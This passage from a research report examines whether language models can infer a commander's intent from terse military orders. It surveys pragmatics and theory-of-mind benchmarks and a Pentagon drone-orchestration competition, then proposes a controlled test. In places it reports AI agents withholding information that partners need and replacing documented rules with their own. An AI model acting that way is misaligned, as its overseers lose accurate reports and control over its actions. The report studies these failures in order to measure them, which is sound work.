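*MA-Bench* is the most relevant test so far of whether a model can find implied tasks, but it and a terse order are hard for nearly opposite reasons. The benchmark's packet is large, incomplete and partly contradictory, and the system has to decide which parts matter. The reader of "SEIZE BRIDGE NLT 0600" has almost nothing to sift and must supply the missing parts from memory. A model could do well on one task and badly on the other. A version of the benchmark that kept the packet but replaced the order with a short radio message would be much closer to an officer's situation,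 because he has usually read the operation order before such a message arrives.

Other researchers use models to write orders rather than read them. In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025), language-model agents draft the part of an operation order that describes how units will move. The software looks up each unit's purpose, its planned positions over time, and then the events that would change its actions. The researchers consider this one of the easier sections because it mostly rephrases existing information. The task doesn't test interpretation, because the agents are given each unit's purpose at the start.

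Such a generator could still help build a test. Researchers could have it write a full order and a terse one for the same scenario, then give only the terse one to another model. Because every unit's purpose would already be recorded, they could check what the second model inferred without needing a panel of officers to agree on an answer key. Officers would still have to confirm that the terse orders resemble those real headquarters send, since a model might abbreviate more helpfully than a tired human does.

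### The drone orchestrator competition

A Pentagon competition may eventually produce results with real vehicles. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Companies enter software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, and the unit expected to award up to $100 million.

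According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, the orchestrator is supposed to turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into machine action. Press reports earlier in 2026 described entries in which a language model translates spoken commands into digital instructions.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the challenge opened, said that commanders should be able to use plain language to specify the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. A message with all four would contain much more than a terse order. At the bridge, the limits could include keeping the deck intact. The software has a harder task when an operator in a hurry gives only the effect and the timing.

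The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced on 19 November 2026 that it had advanced the program (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The competition's rounds get harder, and companies that fail a round drop out. Evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and could work with different kinds of vehicle. The department plans to publish the results after the competition ends, so the announcement gave no figures on how often any entry interpreted a command correctly.

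If the eventual results cover only workload and compatibility, they will not answer that question. Software that never asks "WHICH BRIDGE" makes less work for its operator at first, but it may send the vehicles to the wrong bridge. The results would also need to include counts of misread commands and requests for clarification to show how well the software interprets orders. They would have to separate misheard words from misunderstood ones, because software that transcribes "nine" as "five" has a problem with its microphone or speech recognition, which better reasoning about the operator's intent may not fix.

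## Whether results from everyday language predict how models read orders

There are no published results on terse orders, so we have to extrapolate from tests about parties, car washes and email to predict how a model will read "SEIZE BRIDGE NLT 0600. BDE CROSSES 0630".

### The case for extrapolating

A language model has no separate component for military text. It uses the same parameters to interpret "I have to work" as refusing a dinner invitation and to process the order "BDE CROSSES 0630". Both inferences depend on working out why the speaker said something. If a model does this badly with replies to dinner invitations, which are common in its training text, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better with military orders.

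One experiment suggests that explicit and indirect requests lead to action through a shared mechanism in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that pushes the model towards using a software tool. The researchers found the pattern with coding prompts that contained explicit action verbs, then tested it on requests without one, such as statements that begin "I haven't gotten to". When they removed the pattern on 160 such requests that had led the model to call a tool, 93.1% of the calls stopped. But the pattern may come into play only after the model has interpreted the request, so the result is only weak evidence of whether it understands both kinds equally well.

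Similar weaknesses appear in quite different tests. Agents leave work undone both when a request is indirect and when an instruction is incomplete. Models fail to use what they know about the price of kettles and about where a car has to be. A weakness that appears in several formats will probably appear in another.

Some of the agreement between studies may come from shared test items, though. Ma and colleagues found that most pragmatics datasets reuse or extend earlier ones. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, for example, took their constructed dialogues from several existing collections, including the one by Hu and colleagues.

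### How orders differ from conversation

People are often indirect to be polite, which makes their requests harder to recognize. Commanders shorten orders to save time and usually keep the verb at the front, so models should miss fewer orders than the results for indirect requests suggest. When Chen and colleagues rewrote requests as plain questions or commands, scores didn't fall significantly on any of their three task sets.

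Brevity should increase other errors, because the reader has to infer more of the purpose and a model may read too much into the omission of "INTACT". Dropped words may also do some harm. Chen and colleagues tested ungrammatical rewrites, with missing articles and rearranged clauses, and gpt-5.6-terra lost 9.3 points on ToolTalk while gpt-5.4-mini lost 17.3. However, those rewrites imitated a learner's mistakes, which are less regular than the wording of a clipped order.

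Fixed vocabulary could raise or lower the error rate. A model that applies the sender's definition of "secure" has less to infer than it would in conversation, but one that applies the ordinary meaning will probably make the same mistake in every order that contains the word. Tests of everyday language would not reveal that mistake, so scores on them should be a poorer guide to which of two models reads orders better.

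Officers' shared training should make them agree more about what an order means than strangers do about what is meant in a telephone conversation. That wouldn't change a model's answers, but it would widen the gap between the model and people. The effect may be modest, since the company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study often failed to match their superior's intent. Shared training also lets the sender leave more out of an order, which adds to a model's errors unless its prompt includes the briefing.

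The last difference is that an order calls for a plan, while most tests of pragmatics are multiple choice. Listing "protect the deck" as an option already brings up the deck. Without the options, the model has to think of the deck unprompted and keep track of it while planning, so errors should be more common. However, a free answer leaves room to reason or to ask headquarters a question.

### Whether one test score predicts another

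The best evidence that models strong in one of these skills tend to be strong in the other comes from *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 48 open models 16 sets of questions on pragmatics and 22 on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Average scores on the two correlated at 0.68, so one accounts for a little under half of the variance in the other (0.68² = 0.46).

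Larger models tend to do better at everything, which would produce a correlation even between unrelated skills. To allow for this, Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted each model's pragmatics score from its size, its type of training and its score on one other kind of test. Theory-of-mind scores gave better predictions than scores on general language tests. But all the pragmatics and theory-of-mind tests were multiple-choice, so a model that is good at choosing among options would score higher on both.

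General ability may explain much of the relationship between models' pragmatics scores and how they read orders. *MultiPragEval* (2024) compared 11 models' pragmatics scores with their results on other benchmarks. The pragmatics scores correlated most strongly with scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. If a pragmatics score mostly reflects general ability, it may be no better than a mathematics score at predicting how a model reads orders.

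Gevers and Daelemans (2026) report a more discouraging result in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They checked whether four well-known common-sense tests, and revised versions of them, predict how 23 open models do on eight other tasks. These included about 64 indirect requests and 121 implicatures. No positive correlation with indirect requests remained significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons, and several correlations with implicature were negative. On average, a model moved six places in the ranking between a common-sense test and another task.

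When Gevers and Daelemans also controlled for size, model family and general benchmarks, no correlation with any of the eight tasks remained significant. With only 23 models and that many controls, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and the models are several generations old. Common-sense scores did help predict performance on two tasks, one about false beliefs and one about physical changes. The researchers suggest that these two are the most similar to the common-sense tests in what a model has to do. If so, the best predictor for orders would be a test that, like an order, calls for a plan and has a hidden requirement.

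There is little direct evidence on whether these results transfer to specialist fields. The source domains that Ma and colleagues list include debate, politics, social media and law, but nothing military. In Army tests, TRACLM-v3 beat the general-purpose Llama 3 8B at judging which sentence of doctrine follows another, but not at answering course questions. This hints that general ability carried over much better to questions about the subject than to the text of the doctrine.

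### Predicting someone and adapting to them

A model that can say what a commander wants may still not act on it. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish predicting what another agent will do (literal theory of mind) from adapting one's own behaviour to that agent (functional theory of mind). They argue that most benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind.

Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured how far each model fell short of perfect play:

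regret per round = (points from perfect play − points earned) / number of rounds

Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.048. Its actual regret was 0.971, close to the 1.0 expected from random play. A simple program that kept a table of past results had a regret of 0.083.

Newer models narrowed the gap. Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.121 when it reasoned step by step and had three worked examples. Yet when the researchers told it the opponent's next move, its regret was still 0.238. By contrast, a version of Qwen 32B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a regret of only 0.074 but predicted just 63.7% of moves correctly. The Qwen model's regret rose to 0.906 against an opponent that changed its moves in response to the model's.

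A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls this the "knowing-doing gap", but the Qwen result shows that a model can also act on a meaning better than it can explain it. A model might spare the bridge but explain the order badly, so testing it with questions about the commander's intent would underestimate how well it carries out the order.

#### Newer models in a simulated house

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks. Several agents work in a simulated house, each with private information, and each can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table in a room that another can't enter. At the end, the researchers check whether the agents completed the task and ask each one what the others know.

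None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts, although they answered 45.0% of the questions correctly on average. Requiring success in all three attempts exaggerates the gap between completing tasks and answering questions. Averaged over single attempts, Gemini-Pro still completed only 6.7% of the tasks, while answering 63.3% of the questions correctly.

The way the researchers built the tasks explains some of it. They modeled new tasks on ones that leading models had failed, most often for the hard set. On the standard set, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of tasks but answered only 27.5% of questions. Compared with Gemini-Pro, Gemini-Flash and GPT-5.4 on that set, OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions (34.2%) but completed the fewest tasks (12.5%).

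Juneja and colleagues attributed 93% of the failures they sampled to poor coordination, such as agents withholding information that a partner needed. A unit that finds the deck cracked and doesn't tell headquarters makes the same mistake.

#### Indirect requests and the speaker's beliefs

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, asked models for an action instead of an interpretation. In one story, someone asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the listener knows about the handle, the question is a request, and he should explain that he can't open the window. If both know, and each knows that the other does, the speaker is probably asking whether the window will open anyway. "CAN YOU REACH BRIDGE BY 0600" changes meaning in the same way when both officers know that the road is blocked.

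GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, frequently chose actions that didn't fit what the characters believed. Choosing an action is closer to carrying out an order than answering a question is, but the model still picked from four listed actions.

There is even less evidence on whether a model can foresee how a commander would react to its plan. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 113 works on systems that model other agents. Only two had a main experiment that compared a forecast with a real person's response to an action chosen by the system or experimenter. None of the 25 papers on language models made this comparison in any experiment. One of the two works studied a teaching game and found that better predictions of learners' behaviour went with worse choices of teaching actions.

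### What the findings predict for the bridge order

The table below gives forecasts based on the main findings. The forecasts and confidence levels are this report's judgement, and no study has tested them. Each confidence level is how sure we are that current models, given the order and a normal briefing, would make the mistake noticeably more often than serving officers.

| Finding | Misreading it predicts | Chief reason it might not transfer | Confidence |
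|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: agents rarely ask about a restriction that nobody mentioned | Plans the attack without asking whether the deck matters | "BDE CROSSES 0630" hints at the restriction | High |
| Chen and colleagues: indirect wording makes agents leave work undone | Takes the bridge but leaves the road blocked | The order states its main task openly | Medium |
| *On the Same Wavelength?*: models are too sure of one reading | Picks a bridge without asking which one | The map may show only one likely bridge | Medium |
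| Li and colleagues: models apply requirements that no longer hold | Spares the bridge after the brigade moves to a ford | The cost of attacking without artillery is plain | Medium |
| Juneja and colleagues: agents keep back information that partners need | Finds the deck cracked and doesn't report it | A standing instruction can require damage reports | Medium |
| Liu and colleagues: agents replace documented rules with their own | Reads "SECURE BRIDGE" as an order to attack | A short glossary is easier to follow than a project's files | Medium |
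| Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues: models miss implied meaning in natural conversation | Doesn't connect the crossing with the bridge | The order offers few other ways to connect its two sentences | Low |
| Riemer and colleagues: good predictions don't guarantee suitable actions | Says that the brigade needs the deck, then plans to shell it | The best models rarely miss a comparable requirement in everyday advice | Low |

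The first forecast deserves the most confidence because it depends least on everyday language. A model can overlook an unmentioned restriction as easily in an order about a bridge as in a request about a spreadsheet. The last two forecasts would deserve more confidence if the model were small or old.

The newest models in the studies of requests and hidden requirements belong to the GPT-5.6 family, and none of the studies covers a model released since September 2026. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a stronger model isn't always less sensitive to wording. Chen and colleagues compared three models on 20 combinations of wording and task set. Scores changed significantly in 11 combinations for gpt-5.6-terra, the strongest model, eight for gpt-5.4-mini and one for Kimi-K2.6.

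### A direct test

A better test would change the purpose of an order and check whether the plan changes with it:

> SEIZE BRIDGE. BDE CROSSES 0630

> SEIZE BRIDGE. ENEMY MUST NOT CROSS

Both orders would come with the same briefing. Enemy troops hold the bridge, and artillery would drive them off but probably bring part of it down. The company would lose many soldiers if it attacked without artillery. Under the first order, it has to accept those losses because the brigade needs the bridge intact. Under the second, the company can destroy the bridge, since that also stops the enemy.

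To rule out other reasons for sparing the bridge, the briefing should state that the company has authority to destroy it and that no friendly unit needs it unless the order mentions one. Testers can then measure selectivity as the share of plans that spare the bridge under the first order minus the share that spare it under the second.

Three more versions of each order would help to locate the cause of a failure:

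| Version | Example for the first order | What better results than with the terse order would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose spelled out | SEIZE BRIDGE. PURPOSE: BDE USES BRIDGE 0630 | The model can act on the purpose but has trouble inferring it |
| Irrelevant clause | SEIZE BRIDGE. BDE CROSSES 0630. RATIONS 0800 | Extra text alone affects the plan |
| Plain English | Take control of the bridge. The brigade will cross it at 0630. | Clipped grammar or military vocabulary causes errors |

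Stating the purpose also makes the pair fairer, because "ENEMY MUST NOT CROSS" reveals more of its purpose than "BDE CROSSES 0630" does. The plain-English version changes both the grammar and the vocabulary, so adding a terse order with a glossary would help separate their effects.

The model should write its plan before anyone asks it what the order was for, because the question would be a hint. Asking afterwards would show whether a bad plan came from misunderstanding the purpose or from failing to act on it.

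Serving officers would write plans from the same briefings to provide a baseline. Each officer should see only one order from a pair, since seeing both would reveal what is being tested. A separate group of officers should decide in advance which plans are acceptable, and the markers shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each plan.

#### How many orders it needs

Suppose a model produces an acceptable plan for 90% of plain-English orders and 80% of terse ones. With different orders in each condition, the usual approximation gives the number required per condition:

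n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Testers would therefore need about 200 orders per condition, or about 680 to tell 90% from 85%.

Using the same orders in both conditions reduces the number needed. If 12% of orders fail only in the terse version and 2% fail only in plain English, about 110 orders are enough to detect the difference. Chen and colleagues paired their email questions in this way and analysed them with McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose result changed. In either design, the orders must all be different. Giving a model the bridge order 200 times would show only how consistently it reads that one order.

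#### Testing the prediction itself

This experiment would measure how well models read orders. To learn whether everyday tests could have predicted the result, researchers would also have to record their forecasts beforehand. Jiang and Wang propose such a procedure for a negotiation assistant, in which a forecast of the other person's reply must beat two simpler forecasts that each leave out part of the information.

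For orders, one forecast could use each order's average difficulty and each model's general benchmark scores. A second could add the model's scores on everyday pragmatics. Researchers would fit both on one group of models and test them on another, using the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the plan is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. A forecast of 0.9 therefore scores 0.01 if the plan is acceptable and 0.81 if it isn't, and lower scores are better. If the second forecast did no better than the first, everyday pragmatics scores would have added nothing useful to what general ability already predicts. Simply correlating everyday scores with order scores would require many models, because with ten, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant.
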